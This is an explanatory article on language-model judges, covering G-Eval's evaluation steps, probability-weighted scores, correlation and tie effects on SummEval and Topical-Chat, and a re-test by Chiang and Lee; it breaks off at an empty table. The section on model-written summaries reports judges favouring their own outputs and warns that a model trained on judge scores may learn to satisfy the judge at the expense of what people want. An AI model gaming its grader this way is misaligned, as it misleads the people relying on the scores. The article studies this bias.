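# Evaluation steps and single-criterion prompts for language-model judges

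## Judge prompts and how their agreement with people is measured

A language-model judge is a large language model that grades text, such as a summary of a news article or a chatbot's reply, by following written instructions called a prompt. A holistic prompt asks only for a score for overall quality. A structured prompt names one quality, called a criterion, and may add a definition, a description of each score, a list of steps and a fixed answer format. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) made the structured prompt popular with *G-EVAL*, which found that it agreed with human raters better than earlier automatic methods did. The extra text takes work to write and makes every call to the model longer, so it matters how much each addition improves agreement with human raters over a holistic prompt.

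### Why language models became graders

ROUGE has long been the usual automatic score for summaries. It counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with a reference, which is a summary of the same article written by a person. References cost money to collect, and shared wording is a poor measure of quality. *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compared ROUGE with human ratings of news summaries. The single-word version had a correlation of 0.17 with the ratings for coherence and 0.33 for relevance, where 1 means the same ordering as the human raters and 0 means no relation.

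The references are part of the problem. In *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), experts rated summaries from 1 to 5. The references averaged 3.26 for coherence, while a baseline that copies the opening of the article averaged 4.16. Many of the references were bullet points strung together. Dialogue is harder still, since a good reply may share no words with the one a person gave. *USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) joined the ten most common tokens in a conversation dataset into one nonsensical reply and used it for every conversation. This reply scored 25.6 on a standard word-overlap measure, 3.6 points above a trained dialogue model.

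A language model can grade a text without a reference. Zhong and colleagues' UniEval answers one yes/no question per criterion, such as "Is this a coherent summary to the document?", and its score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". *GPTScore* (Fu, Ng and colleagues, 2023) skips the training that UniEval needs. It puts the task and the criterion into an instruction, then scores a text by adding up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the text's words. The judges that came next produce a number when asked for one.

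### Building up a judge prompt

One summary in the SummEval collection is about a guard at Buckingham Palace who slipped on a manhole cover. Its first sentence names the tourist who filmed the fall and its second begins "he lost his footing", so the tourist seems to be the one who fell. The experts gave the summary 4.7 for fluency, 3.7 for relevance, 2.7 for coherence and 2.0 for consistency with the article. A holistic prompt might read: "Here is a news article and a summary of it. How good is the summary, from 1 to 5?" A single overall score would not show the differences between the experts' four ratings, and the prompt doesn't specify how much each quality should count.

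A prompt for coherence alone can grow out of the same question by these additions:

1. The criterion name. The question becomes "How coherent is the summary, from 1 to 5?"
2. A definition. The SummEval definition, which G-Eval copies, calls coherence "the collective quality of all sentences" and adds that a summary should build from one sentence to the next instead of heaping up related information.
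3. Score descriptions, which say what a given score means on this criterion. The coherence prompt in *DHP Benchmark* (2024) has one level for a summary that lacks structure and is difficult to follow, and another for a well-structured summary with very few minor problems.
4. Evaluation steps, a numbered procedure. G-Eval has three for coherence: read the article and find its main topic and key points; check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order; assign a score from 1 to 5.
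5. The output form. G-Eval ends with the words "Evaluation Form (scores ONLY)" and the blank "Coherence:", which the judge fills in.
6. A rule for reading off the score, which sits outside the prompt. The simplest rule takes the number that the judge prints. G-Eval instead uses a probability-weighted score, Σ p(s) × s, where p(s) is the probability that the judge gives to score s. If a judge puts 0.6 on a score of 3 and 0.4 on a score of 4, the result is 3.4.

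Few published prompts contain all of this. G-Eval's coherence prompt has no score descriptions, while its prompt for rating the engagingness of dialogue replies has three, which Mehri and Eskenazi wrote for human raters. *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (2023) describes only the ends of the scale, which for fluency are 0 for "disfluency" and 100 for "perfect fluency". Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, divide the prompt differently, into a task description, a definition with rating criteria, the text to grade and a closing sentence that elicits the rating, with evaluation steps optional. A claim that "adding criteria" helped may therefore refer to a name, a definition or a full set of score descriptions, and readers have to compare the prompts with and without the criteria to find out which.

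A prompt's evaluation steps can also conflict with its definition of the criterion. G-Eval's second step is to check whether the summary covers the key points of the article, which is close to what SummEval calls relevance, so the steps widen a criterion that the definition had kept narrow. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) reused G-Eval's SummEval prompts with slight changes. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2025) found that judges improved only a little when given highly detailed instructions.

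Holistic and structured prompts are not always easy to tell apart. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) starts with a prompt that lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail together, then adds one sentence on what matters for the type of task. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a 2026 survey by Chen, Han and colleagues, sorts scoring schemes into holistic ones that give one overall judgment, analytic ones that score several qualities separately, and atomic ones that break quality into yes/no items. It classifies G-Eval as analytic and MT-Bench, a 2023 benchmark for chat assistants, as holistic.

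### Two senses of chain-of-thought

Papers use "chain-of-thought" both for evaluation steps and for the reasoning a judge writes about a particular text, so results that seem to conflict are often about different methods.

In G-Eval, a model writes the evaluation steps before any summary is scored. It receives the task description and the definition of the criterion, followed by the line "Evaluation Steps:", and writes the procedure. Liu and colleagues call this auto chain-of-thought. The model does this once per criterion, and the same steps then precede every summary in the dataset, so they contain nothing specific to any one summary.

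Written reasoning is new for each text. For the palace summary, it might include the observation that "he" appears to refer to the tourist. It makes every answer longer and is possible only where the output form leaves room for it. G-Eval's form does not. In its prompt for engaging replies, the third step calls for a brief explanation, but the form below it permits only scores. A language model produces its answer from left to right, so the score can draw on reasoning written before it but not on an explanation written after it.

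### The two sets of human ratings

Much of the evidence on judge prompts rests on SummEval and on a smaller set of dialogue ratings.

For SummEval, Fabbri and colleagues collected 1,600 summaries that 16 systems had produced for 100 articles from the CNN/DailyMail news corpus. Five crowd workers and three experts who had written about summarisation scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Coherence applies to the summary as a whole, and fluency applies to its individual sentences. Consistency is whether the article supports every statement in the summary. Relevance is whether the summary includes the important content and leaves out the rest.

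After the first round of scoring, the experts' agreement was 0.41 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, compared with 0.49 for the crowd workers. The experts then looked at one another's scores and rechecked those that differed by more than two points, and their agreement rose to 0.71. Some of that rise may be conformity, a risk that Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge. Expert and crowd averages were almost uncorrelated, and the crowd workers' scores hardly varied from one criterion to another, possibly because a general impression influenced all four. Fabbri and colleagues tested automatic metrics against the experts alone, so a high score on that test means agreement with three specialists. All but three of the systems averaged above 4.6 for consistency, near the top of the scale, which leaves a judge few real differences to detect.

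The dialogue ratings come from Mehri and Eskenazi, who sampled 60 conversations from Topical-Chat, a collection in which the speakers use facts supplied to them. For each conversation they gathered six possible next replies: four from one model under different settings, the original human reply, and a new human reply. Six dialogue researchers rated the replies, with three rating each one. They scored each reply from 1 to 3 on whether it was natural, maintained the context and was interesting, 0 or 1 on whether it was understandable and whether it used the supplied fact, and from 1 to 5 on overall quality. Later papers follow Zhong and colleagues in calling four of these qualities naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness. In SummEval, "coherence" means that the sentences of a summary fit together, while in Topical-Chat it means that a reply continues the conversation.

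The Topical-Chat raters agreed most on overall quality, with a Spearman correlation between raters of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for interest and 0.49 for naturalness. This is weak evidence in favour of holistic questions, because the raters answered the overall-quality question last, with their answers on the separate qualities in front of them. Human replies averaged 4.25 and 4.80 for overall quality and the model's replies between 2.3 and 2.8, so a judge that did little more than tell human replies from the model's would also correlate with the ratings.

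### Correlation, and what to correlate over

A judge's agreement with people is usually measured as the correlation between the human scores h and the judge's scores j for the same texts. Three types of correlation are common, and all range from −1 to 1.

Pearson's r measures how closely the points lie to a straight line when one plots j against h:

r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(jᵢ − j̄) / √[Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(jᵢ − j̄)²]

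Here h̄ and j̄ are the two averages. Spearman's ρ is the same formula applied to ranks, with texts that share a score sharing their average rank, so it rewards the right order whatever the spacing. Kendall's τ looks at pairs of texts. A pair is concordant if judge and humans put the same text ahead, and discordant if they put different texts ahead. With C concordant and D discordant pairs, T_h pairs tied only in the human scores and T_j tied only in the judge's, the common variant is

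τ_b = (C − D) / √[(C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_j)]

None of the three measures shows whether a judge is stricter than people. A judge that scores every text exactly one point below the human score still gets a perfect 1 on all of them.

The correlation also depends on which texts are compared together. On SummEval, a dataset-level correlation pools all 1,600 summaries, while a document-level correlation is computed separately for the 16 summaries of each article and then averaged over the 100 articles. The document-level figure depends only on how well a judge distinguishes between summaries of the same article, while pooling also rewards it for correctly scoring one article's summaries above another's. Fu and colleagues, following earlier practice, used document-level correlations for summaries and dataset-level correlations for dialogue.

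The way scores are grouped can change the correlation a lot. When Chiang and Lee had ChatGPT score groundedness in Topical-Chat with evaluation steps and a score-only form, Pearson's r was 0.31 over the whole dataset but 0.69 within conversations. They report that the two methods mostly favour the same prompts, which supports comparisons within one paper. Figures from different papers may not be comparable unless they use the same grouping. A third option, averaging each system's scores before correlating, gives different values again and measures how well a metric ranks systems, which is easier than grading single texts.

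### How ties distort comparisons

Judges that output whole numbers give many texts the same score. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, found that a GPT-4 judge gave both translations the same score in 47 to 70 per cent of pairs, depending on the languages, while two metrics with continuous scores did so in at most 1.3 per cent.

Suppose people give four summaries the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4. A coarse judge gives them 2, 2, 3 and 3, and a finer judge gives them 2.1, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.1. Of the six pairs of summaries, the coarse judge orders four correctly and ties the other two, so τ_b = 4 / √(4 × 6) = 0.82. The finer judge ties none and orders five correctly and one incorrectly, so τ_b = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

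| Measure | Coarse judge | Finer judge |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's τ_b | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Pearson's r | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Kendall's τ_a | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Share of pairs correct, ties included | 0.67 | 0.83 |

The finer judge orders more pairs correctly but has a lower τ_b. It got one right and one wrong of the two pairs that the coarse judge tied, which gives a lower τ_b than two ties would. The older variant τ_a divides C − D by the total number of pairs, so it is the same for both judges. A drop in τ_b after a switch from integer to continuous scores is therefore weak evidence that the judge got worse. Liu and colleagues give this warning about their own integer scores and suggest Spearman's ρ as a fairer guide, but in this example ρ is also higher for the coarse judge.

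Deutsch and colleagues propose the measure in the last row, the share of pairs that the judge correctly orders or correctly ties. It has the opposite weakness, because when people give many texts the same score, as they do for consistency in SummEval, a judge with continuous scores almost never produces the ties that would count as correct. They correct for this with tie calibration, which treats scores closer than some threshold as equal and picks, for each metric, the threshold that gives the best result.

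Document-level averages can also mislead when a judge gives every summary of an article the same score, because the correlation for that article is undefined and in practice is left out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues sorted one metric's continuous scores into a handful of equal-width bins, and its τ_b rose by a large margin, partly because the difficult groups were no longer included in the calculation. The problem is most likely in small groups with few score levels, such as six replies scored 0 or 1 for groundedness. A comparison between integer and continuous scores should report the number of groups included alongside the correlation.

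## G-Eval: generated steps, a form and weighted scores

G-Eval turns a person's definition of one criterion into a score, usually between 1 and 5. A language model writes the evaluation steps, the judge fills in a form, and a formula averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. Liu and colleagues also tested the method without some of these parts, and the differences in results give a first estimate of how much each part contributes.

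### How the prompt comes together

People write the opening of the prompt, which starts with a task introduction. The introduction tells the judge that it will receive one summary of a news article and should "rate the summary on one metric". It also includes the line "keep this document open while reviewing", which suits a human annotator better than a language model. The criterion definition comes next. For coherence, it starts with the name and scale, "Coherence (1-5)", and borrows a question from the Document Understanding Conferences, where researchers compared summarisation systems. By that standard, a summary should be "well-structured and well-organized".

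A language model then writes the evaluation steps. Liu and colleagues argue that some criteria need more guidance than a definition, and that writing it by hand for every task takes too long. Someone still has to proofread the generated steps. For example, in a diagram in the group's May 2023 preprint, the last step for coherence has a scale "of 1 to 10" on which 5 is the highest score.

OpenAI's *How to evaluate a summarization task*, a guide that adapts G-Eval, gives prompts for all four SummEval criteria. For consistency, the steps are to identify the main facts in the article, check the summary for claims that the article does not support, and assign a score. The prompt already defines a consistent summary as one that contains only statements the article entails, so the steps mostly turn that definition into a procedure. The relevance steps do the same with a definition that rules out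 redundant and excess information.

Unlike the others, the fluency prompt describes each score on a scale from 1 to 3, and its steps are only to read the summary and score it by those descriptions. Microsoft's *Evaluating the performance of LLM summarization prompts with G-Eval* also gives the fluency scale as 1 to 3, although the SummEval experts used 1 to 5.

The judge receives the task introduction, definition, steps, article, summary and form in a single prompt. Each prompt covers one criterion, so a summary needs four prompts. In Liu and colleagues' example, the article is about Paul Merson renewing a quarrel with Andros Townsend, whom Tottenham had brought on seven minutes before the end of a football match. In the summary, Merson is mistakenly the substitute. The summary's coherence score is 2.59. The mistake is a consistency error, but the judge compares the summary with the article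 in the second coherence step, so it may have lowered the coherence score as well.

### From the form to a weighted score

The prompt ends at the blank after "Coherence:", so the model produces a digit next. A language model picks each token (a word, part of a word or a digit) from a probability distribution, which here covers the possible scores. Liu and colleagues identified two problems with taking the most likely score. One digit, often 3 on a five-point scale, tends to dominate, which leaves little variation to correlate with human ratings. Models also tend to answer in whole numbers even when prompted for decimals, which gives many summaries the same score.

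The weighted score, Σ p(s) × s, uses the whole distribution. Suppose a judge has these probabilities for the coherence of two summaries:

| Summary | p(1) | p(2) | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Likeliest score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 3 | 3.20 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 3 | 2.70 |

The sum for summary A is 0.05 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.45 × 3 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.10 × 5 = 3.20. The summaries tie at 3 under the simple rule, but A is half a point ahead under the weighted rule because the second most probable score was 4 for A and 2 for B.

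Liu and colleagues could read the score probabilities directly from GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003). OpenAI did not release them for GPT-4 at the time, so the researchers estimated them from the share of answers that gave each score when GPT-4 answered each prompt 20 times. They set the temperature to 1, which makes the model draw answers in proportion to its own probabilities. For four criteria and 1,600 summaries, that comes to 128,000 answers.

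Averaging 20 answers gives only a rough estimate, which is always a multiple of 0.05. With the probabilities in the table, its standard error is about 0.2 for either summary. A second run of the whole procedure would put B level with or ahead of A about 6 per cent of the time, even though A's true score is half a point higher. Ties and reversals would be more common if the gap were smaller.

### Results on SummEval

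This table shows document-level correlations (Spearman's ρ). The rows below the full GPT-4 version are for versions with parts removed. The plain prompt contains only an instruction for GPT-4 to score a summary from 1 to 5 on a named criterion, with no task introduction, definition or steps.

| Judge | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average as published | Mean of the four columns |
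|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniEval | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.426 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| GPTScore | 0.434 | 0.449 | 0.403 | 0.381 | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| G-Eval, GPT-3.5 | 0.440 | 0.386 | 0.424 | 0.385 | 0.401 | 0.409 |
| G-Eval, GPT-3.5, no weighting | 0.359 | 0.361 | 0.339 | 0.327 | 0.346 | 0.347 |
| G-Eval, GPT-4 | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.506 | 0.547 | 0.514 | 0.536 |
| G-Eval, GPT-4, no weighting | 0.560 | 0.501 | 0.505 | 0.511 | 0.502 | 0.519 |
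| G-Eval, GPT-4, no steps | 0.564 | 0.493 | 0.483 | 0.538 | 0.500 | 0.520 |
| Plain prompt, GPT-4 | 0.513 | 0.421 | 0.447 | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.465 |

With GPT-4, G-Eval had a higher correlation than every earlier method on all four criteria. Its lead over UniEval, a much smaller model trained for evaluation, was tiny for coherence and large for relevance. The best ROUGE variant had an average correlation of 0.205.

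The GPT-3.5 version of G-Eval had the same steps, form and weighting but still fell short of UniEval. It did not clearly beat GPTScore either, which is a more telling comparison because Liu and colleagues ran both methods on text-davinci-003. GPTScore has no evaluation steps or form and does not ask the model for a score. G-Eval was ahead by 0.021 or less on coherence, fluency and relevance, and behind by 0.063 on consistency. Liu and colleagues take the first three results as evidence for form filling, but on this model the structured prompt gave almost no improvement over GPTScore.

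Several of the published averages do not match their columns, seemingly because of a late change to the fluency figures. In the preprint, Liu and colleagues reported 0.455 for the GPT-4 version's fluency, 0.438 without the weighting and 0.403 without the steps. The last two figures reproduce the averages of 0.502 and 0.500, which Liu and colleagues kept in the published paper even though the fluency figures had risen. The headline average of 0.514 matches neither version, because the preprint's columns average 0.523 and the published ones 0.536. The comparisons below use the published columns.

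### What each part added

| Change | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding steps (GPT-4) | +0.018 | +0.014 | +0.023 | +0.009 | +0.016 |
| Adding weighting (GPT-4) | +0.022 | +0.006 | +0.001 | +0.036 | +0.016 |
| Adding weighting (GPT-3.5) | +0.081 | +0.025 | +0.085 | +0.058 | +0.062 |
| Adding task introduction and definition to the plain prompt (GPT-4) | +0.051 | +0.072 | +0.036 | +0.059 | +0.055 |
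| Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, full method | +0.142 | +0.121 | +0.082 | +0.162 | +0.127 |

G-Eval is known for chain-of-thought judging because of these steps, but their effect is small. Liu and colleagues say fluency benefits most. In the preprint, the steps raised the correlation for fluency by 0.052, from 0.403 to 0.455, compared with gains of 0.009 to 0.018 for the other three criteria. In the published figures, the fluency gain is 0.023, hardly more than for coherence. Fluency's lead is also odd if GPT-4 received the one-line instruction in the fluency prompt that OpenAI prints. Chiang and Lee could not reproduce the published correlations from the data that Liu and colleagues released.

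Chance could account for a gain of this size. The correlation for each article is based on 16 summaries, and if the true value is near 0.5, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.2. Averaging over 100 articles reduces the error to about 0.02, as large as the gain from the steps. The comparison is more reliable than that figure suggests, because both variants grade the same summaries and share much of the error. But Liu and colleagues report no significance test, and randomly sampling 20 answers from GPT-4 adds more noise.

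Another 2023 experiment, in *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator*, found no gain from adding G-Eval-style steps to prompts whose criteria were already calibrated. The average ρ on SummEval was 0.523 with or without the steps. The paper's explanation is that grading a text is not a chain of deductions like a mathematical proof, so a list of steps does little more than clarify the criterion, which is unnecessary when the criterion is already good. The consistency prompt fits this explanation well, since its steps add little to its definition.

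The definition and task introduction did more, together accounting for about three-quarters of the difference between the plain prompt and the full method. Liu and colleagues removed both at once, so their separate effects are unknown, though the introduction contains little that would help anyone grade a summary. The definition may help partly because it comes from SummEval. The relevance definition in the OpenAI guide states that annotators "were instructed to penalize" redundancy. This prompt gives the judge the human raters' criteria, which a plain request for a relevance score omits. A definition written just for the judge might help less on a task that has no existing instructions for raters.

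It is also unclear whether the plain prompt used the average of 20 answers. If it did not, some of the 0.055 difference comes from the weighting.

Weighting helped GPT-3.5 about four times as much as GPT-4, but the two tests also used different kinds of weights. GPT-3.5's weights were its actual probabilities, while GPT-4's were estimates from 20 answers. Liu and colleagues do not say how they chose GPT-4's single score for the unweighted version. If they took one random answer at temperature 1, part of the improvement would come from averaging out that answer's randomness.

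### Why Kendall's τ moves the other way

Removing the weighting from the GPT-4 version of G-Eval lowers Spearman's ρ but raises the average Kendall's τ from 0.418 to 0.446. Liu and colleagues attribute the rise in τ to the many ties between whole-number scores.

Breaking ties can lower τ_b even when most of the new distinctions are right. Suppose there are 100 pairs of summaries that people never tie. A judge that gives whole numbers orders 48 pairs correctly and 12 incorrectly, and ties the other 40, so its τ_b is (48 − 12) / √(60 × 100) = 0.46. If weighted scores break all 40 ties, 24 correctly and 16 incorrectly, the judge now orders 72 pairs correctly and 28 incorrectly, and τ_b falls to (72 − 28) / 100 = 0.44. To raise τ_b, the judge would have to get at least 26 of the 40 right.

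When both people and the judge tie two summaries, the pair has no effect on τ_b. If weighting then separates the judge's scores by a few hundredths, the pair increases the denominator but cannot count as correct, so weighting can only do harm for such pairs.

The results by criterion fit this account. In SummEval, human ratings for consistency cluster near the top of the scale, so ties should be most common there. Removing the weighting raised GPT-4's τ most on consistency, from 0.425 to 0.459. It raised GPT-3.5's τ only on consistency, from 0.318 to 0.344. On the other three criteria, weighting improved GPT-3.5's ordering enough to outweigh the advantage that ties give.

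### Dialogue and hallucination

On the Topical-Chat ratings, G-Eval averaged a Spearman correlation of 0.588 with GPT-4 and 0.585 with GPT-3.5, well above UniEval's 0.417. GPT-3.5 was better than GPT-4 at scoring how engaging a reply was (0.691 against 0.631) and slightly better on groundedness. Liu and colleagues conclude that the benchmark is relatively easy for G-Eval. Both judges may have done little more than distinguish the human replies from the model's. Liu and colleagues ran no ablations on dialogue, so these figures don't show whether the steps or the weighting helped.

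QAGS is a benchmark for hallucination, which in summarisation means a statement that the article does not support. It contains human judgments of summaries from CNN/DailyMail, where summaries copy a lot from the article, and XSum, where they reword more. Average ρ was 0.611 for G-Eval with GPT-4, 0.575 for UniEval and 0.461 for G-Eval with GPT-3.5. BARTScore, which scores a text by the probability a trained language model assigns to it, nearly matched G-Eval with GPT-4 on CNN/DailyMail (0.680 against 0.685) but fell far below it on XSum (0.159 against 0.537).

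The QAGS prompt has little in common with the SummEval prompt. It consists of a heading on factual consistency, the article, the summary, the question "Does the summary contain factual inconsistency?" and then "Answer:", with no evaluation steps or scale. GPT-4 therefore got its good result on QAGS with a short yes/no question about one criterion, much like UniEval's questions. This is slight evidence against the need for a longer prompt.

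### What the ablations leave open

Liu and colleagues never tested a holistic prompt. In the preprint, every variant kept the criterion definition. The published paper added the plain prompt, which drops the definition but still names each criterion and asks about it separately. The full method's lead of 0.07 is therefore over a prompt that already separates the criteria. These results don't show how much a judge gains from scoring coherence and relevance separately instead of giving a single score for quality.

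The ablations also did not test whether it helps to have the judge write an analysis of the summary before scoring it. Liu and colleagues tested the steps only with GPT-4, and they compared generated steps with no steps, but not with steps written by a person. The experiment could not distinguish between a model writing a poor list for one criterion and steps being unhelpful in general.

Within SummEval, the choice of model mattered about eight times as much as the steps. The same holds for QAGS, where switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 added 0.150 to the average ρ. Topical-Chat is the exception, with a difference of 0.003. In 2023, a team choosing between writing better steps and paying for the better judge would have done better to pay for the judge when grading summaries, but could have saved its money when grading dialogue. These figures are no reason to expect the same ratio with today's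 models.

Companies that adopted the design kept only parts of it. The OpenAI guide keeps the definitions and steps but takes a single score at temperature 0 and mentions weighting only as a possible improvement. Google Cloud's *Metric prompt templates for model-based evaluation* has criteria, a rating rubric and evaluation steps, but asks for step-by-step explanations where G-Eval permits only scores. Its template for summaries also uses one rating for groundedness, conciseness, fluency and other qualities, combining G-Eval's detail with the single overall score of a holistic prompt.

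### The preference for model-written summaries

Liu and colleagues also checked whether G-Eval favours text written by a language model. They used summaries from *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023), for which Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues paid freelance writers to summarise 100 news articles in about 50 words each and had a GPT-3.5 model write summaries of the same length. For each article, annotators chose one of the two summaries or called them equally good. Liu and colleagues grouped the pairs by the annotators' choice and averaged the scores from the GPT-4 version of G-Eval within each group.

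The GPT-3.5 summaries scored higher in every group, including the one where annotators had preferred the human summaries. The scores still partly reflected annotators' preferences, since human summaries scored better when annotators preferred them than when they did not. The gaps were small, since the chart of the results spans only 3.75 to 4.

Liu and colleagues suggest as one explanation that summaries of this quality are hard to rank. The annotators' agreement on overall preference was barely above chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07. Different annotators would have put many of the pairs in another group, so it is hard to call the judge wrong about any of them. But unreliable labels do not explain why the scores favor the same source in all three groups. A judge with no preference would have given the two sources about the same average score.

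Liu and colleagues' other explanation is that a model may apply the same standard of quality when it writes and when it grades, which would produce a consistent bias. This explanation requires GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to have similar standards, which they assume. They also warn that if developers train a model on scores from such a judge, the model may learn to satisfy the judge's criteria and drift away from what people want.

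The data from Zhang and colleagues suggest a third possibility, that the model's summaries were better on some criteria. Crowd workers rated them 4.40 for relevance, against 4.26 for the freelancers' summaries, and found 98 per cent of them faithful to the article, against 93 per cent. The freelancers were ahead on coherence, 4.39 to 4.26. A judge could agree with these ratings and still prefer the model on average. The GPT-3.5 summaries also stayed closer to the source, copying stretches of 12 words on average, compared with 2 for the freelancers. A judge whose evaluation steps include checking the summary against the article might reward this closeness, but nobody has tested that on these summaries.

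The same annotators reached an alpha of 0.32 when asked which summary contained more facts. They agreed more when asked about this one quality than when asked for an overall preference. The Topical-Chat ratings showed the reverse pattern, with raters agreeing most on overall quality. The summary annotators did not have a list of separate ratings in front of them when they gave their overall preference.

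Small judges still favour model-written summaries. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, had nine models with about 1 to 12 billion parameters pick the better of two summaries, with a holistic prompt and each pair shown in both orders. The judges rarely chose the human summary, and all but one chose the model's more often the more its wording differed from the human version. They did so even for summaries by a model with 1 billion parameters, so a judge's preference for its own output cannot be the whole cause. Some of the preference may be justified, because about half of the human summaries were the reference summaries from CNN/DailyMail, which Zhang and colleagues' annotators rated below the output of most systems.

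Stronger judges have given the opposite result. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 both to write summaries and to grade them. Each judge scored four criteria and then ranked all the summaries of a document, and the researchers ignored its judgements of its own summaries. The judges preferred the human summaries to each model's in 70 to 95 per cent of comparisons, close to the human annotators' 66 to 90 per cent. The result may not carry over to short news articles, because the documents included very long texts and research papers. On the research papers, the human lead in informativeness grew from 0.18 points for the shortest third to 0.54 for the longest.

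Scoring one criterion at a time, as G-Eval does, does not stop judges from favoring their own writing. When Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues counted each model's vote on its own summaries, the human lead on informativeness and faithfulness shrank for all five models. On coherence, the human summaries went from leading GPT-5.4 by 0.02 to trailing it by 0.13. If the human summaries' average stayed the same, a shift of 0.15 from one vote in five means that GPT-5.4 scored its own coherence roughly 0.75 points higher than the other four judges did. The human lead over Gemini on coherence also reversed, from +0.06 to −0.02. Anyone comparing several models therefore needs a judge that is not among them or a panel that leaves out each model's vote on itself.

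## A re-test of G-Eval's steps and score-only form

Liu and colleagues tested evaluation steps with only one judge, GPT-4, and most of the gains they reported were below 0.02. Chiang and Lee wanted to know whether such small differences are statistically significant, and whether steps also help another model on another task. They also questioned the form at the end of the prompt, because it lets the judge output only a number. Their paper came out in December 2023 under a slightly altered title, *A Closer Look into Using Large Language Models for Automatic Evaluation*.

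### The design

Chiang and Lee used ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-0613) as the judge because they wanted one that anyone could afford, and few people had access to GPT-4 at the time. They also tried Falcon-40B-Instruct, then the best open model on a public leaderboard, but it followed the instructions too poorly to be useful. ChatGPT graded the SummEval summaries and the Topical-Chat replies on four criteria each. For every text and criterion, they sampled 20 answers at temperature 1 and averaged the scores.

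All the prompts for a criterion shared a task description and a definition. Some also had evaluation steps, and the closing lines took one of four forms:

- **Score only** is G-Eval's form, a blank after the name of the criterion.
- **Free text** is a question, such as "How coherent is the summary?", with the scale in brackets and no limit on the answer. Chiang and Lee had used it in an earlier method of their own.
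- **Rate then explain** asks for the rating and, on the next line, a rationale.
- **Analyse then rate** asks for a short analysis of the text and then the rating.

They did not run every combination. On SummEval, steps appeared only with the score-only form.

Chiang and Lee calculated Pearson's r over each whole dataset and Kendall's τ within each article or conversation. To compare two values of r they used Williams's test, which is meant for two correlations that share a set of scores, in this case the human ratings. Let r₁ and r₂ be two prompts' correlations with the human ratings, r₁₂ the correlation between the two prompts' own scores, r̄ the mean of r₁ and r₂, and n the number of texts. Then

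t = (r₁ − r₂) √[(n − 1)(1 + r₁₂) / (2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + r̄²(1 − r₁₂)³)]

with K = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂² + 2r₁r₂r₁₂. The more alike the two prompts' scores are, the smaller the difference that the test can detect. Suppose r₁ and r₂ are both near 0.4 and r₁₂ is 0.8. With 1,600 summaries, a difference of about 0.03 is significant at the 5 per cent level, but with 360 dialogue replies it takes about 0.06. The test also treats all texts as independent, although 16 summaries share each article, so the real thresholds are probably somewhat higher.

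### Steps with the score-only form

| Criterion | r, no steps | r, steps | τ, no steps | τ, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval: coherence | 0.344 | 0.450 | 0.248 | 0.359 |
| SummEval: consistency | 0.328 | 0.370 | 0.185 | 0.286 |
| SummEval: fluency | 0.361 | 0.319 | 0.177 | 0.203 |
| SummEval: relevance | 0.353 | 0.403 | 0.248 | 0.327 |
| Topical-Chat: naturalness | 0.408 | 0.393 | 0.331 | 0.358 |
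| Topical-Chat: coherence | 0.443 | 0.468 | 0.404 | 0.391 |
| Topical-Chat: engagingness | 0.557 | 0.549 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
| Topical-Chat: groundedness | 0.358 | 0.311 | 0.582 | 0.566 |

On SummEval, the steps raised r for coherence, consistency and relevance but lowered it for fluency. All four changes were significant. The average gain in r was 0.039, larger than the gain Liu and colleagues found with GPT-4, although they used a different correlation measure. The gain may have been larger because a weaker judge benefits more from guidance.

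For fluency, r fell but τ rose from 0.177 to 0.203, so the steps may have helped ChatGPT rank summaries of the same article while making its scores less comparable between articles. It is hard to see how they could do either, because the three steps are only to read the summary, evaluate its fluency by the criteria provided, and provide the rating. If a list with so little content can change r by 0.042, the gains of 0.042 for consistency and 0.050 for relevance may also have little to do with the content of the steps. The gain of 0.106 for coherence is harder to dismiss, because the coherence steps add to the definition by having the judge find the article's key points and check their order in the summary.

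The evaluation steps gave no reliable gain on Topical-Chat. The differences in r for naturalness, coherence and engagingness were at most 0.025, and none was significant. For groundedness, r fell by 0.047, which Chiang and Lee call a drastic decrease. But when they calculated r within conversations, the steps raised it from 0.666 to 0.685. So these results are only weak evidence that the steps help or harm.

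Chiang and Lee's explanation is that generated steps often just paraphrase the criterion and the instructions. This fits the dialogue prompts well. The groundedness prompt already defines 0 as ignoring the supplied fact and 1 as using it well, and the steps are to identify the fact, check whether the reply uses it, and give a 0 or a 1.

### Four ways to ask for a score

The output form made a bigger difference than the steps. These are the values of r on SummEval:

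| Prompt | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
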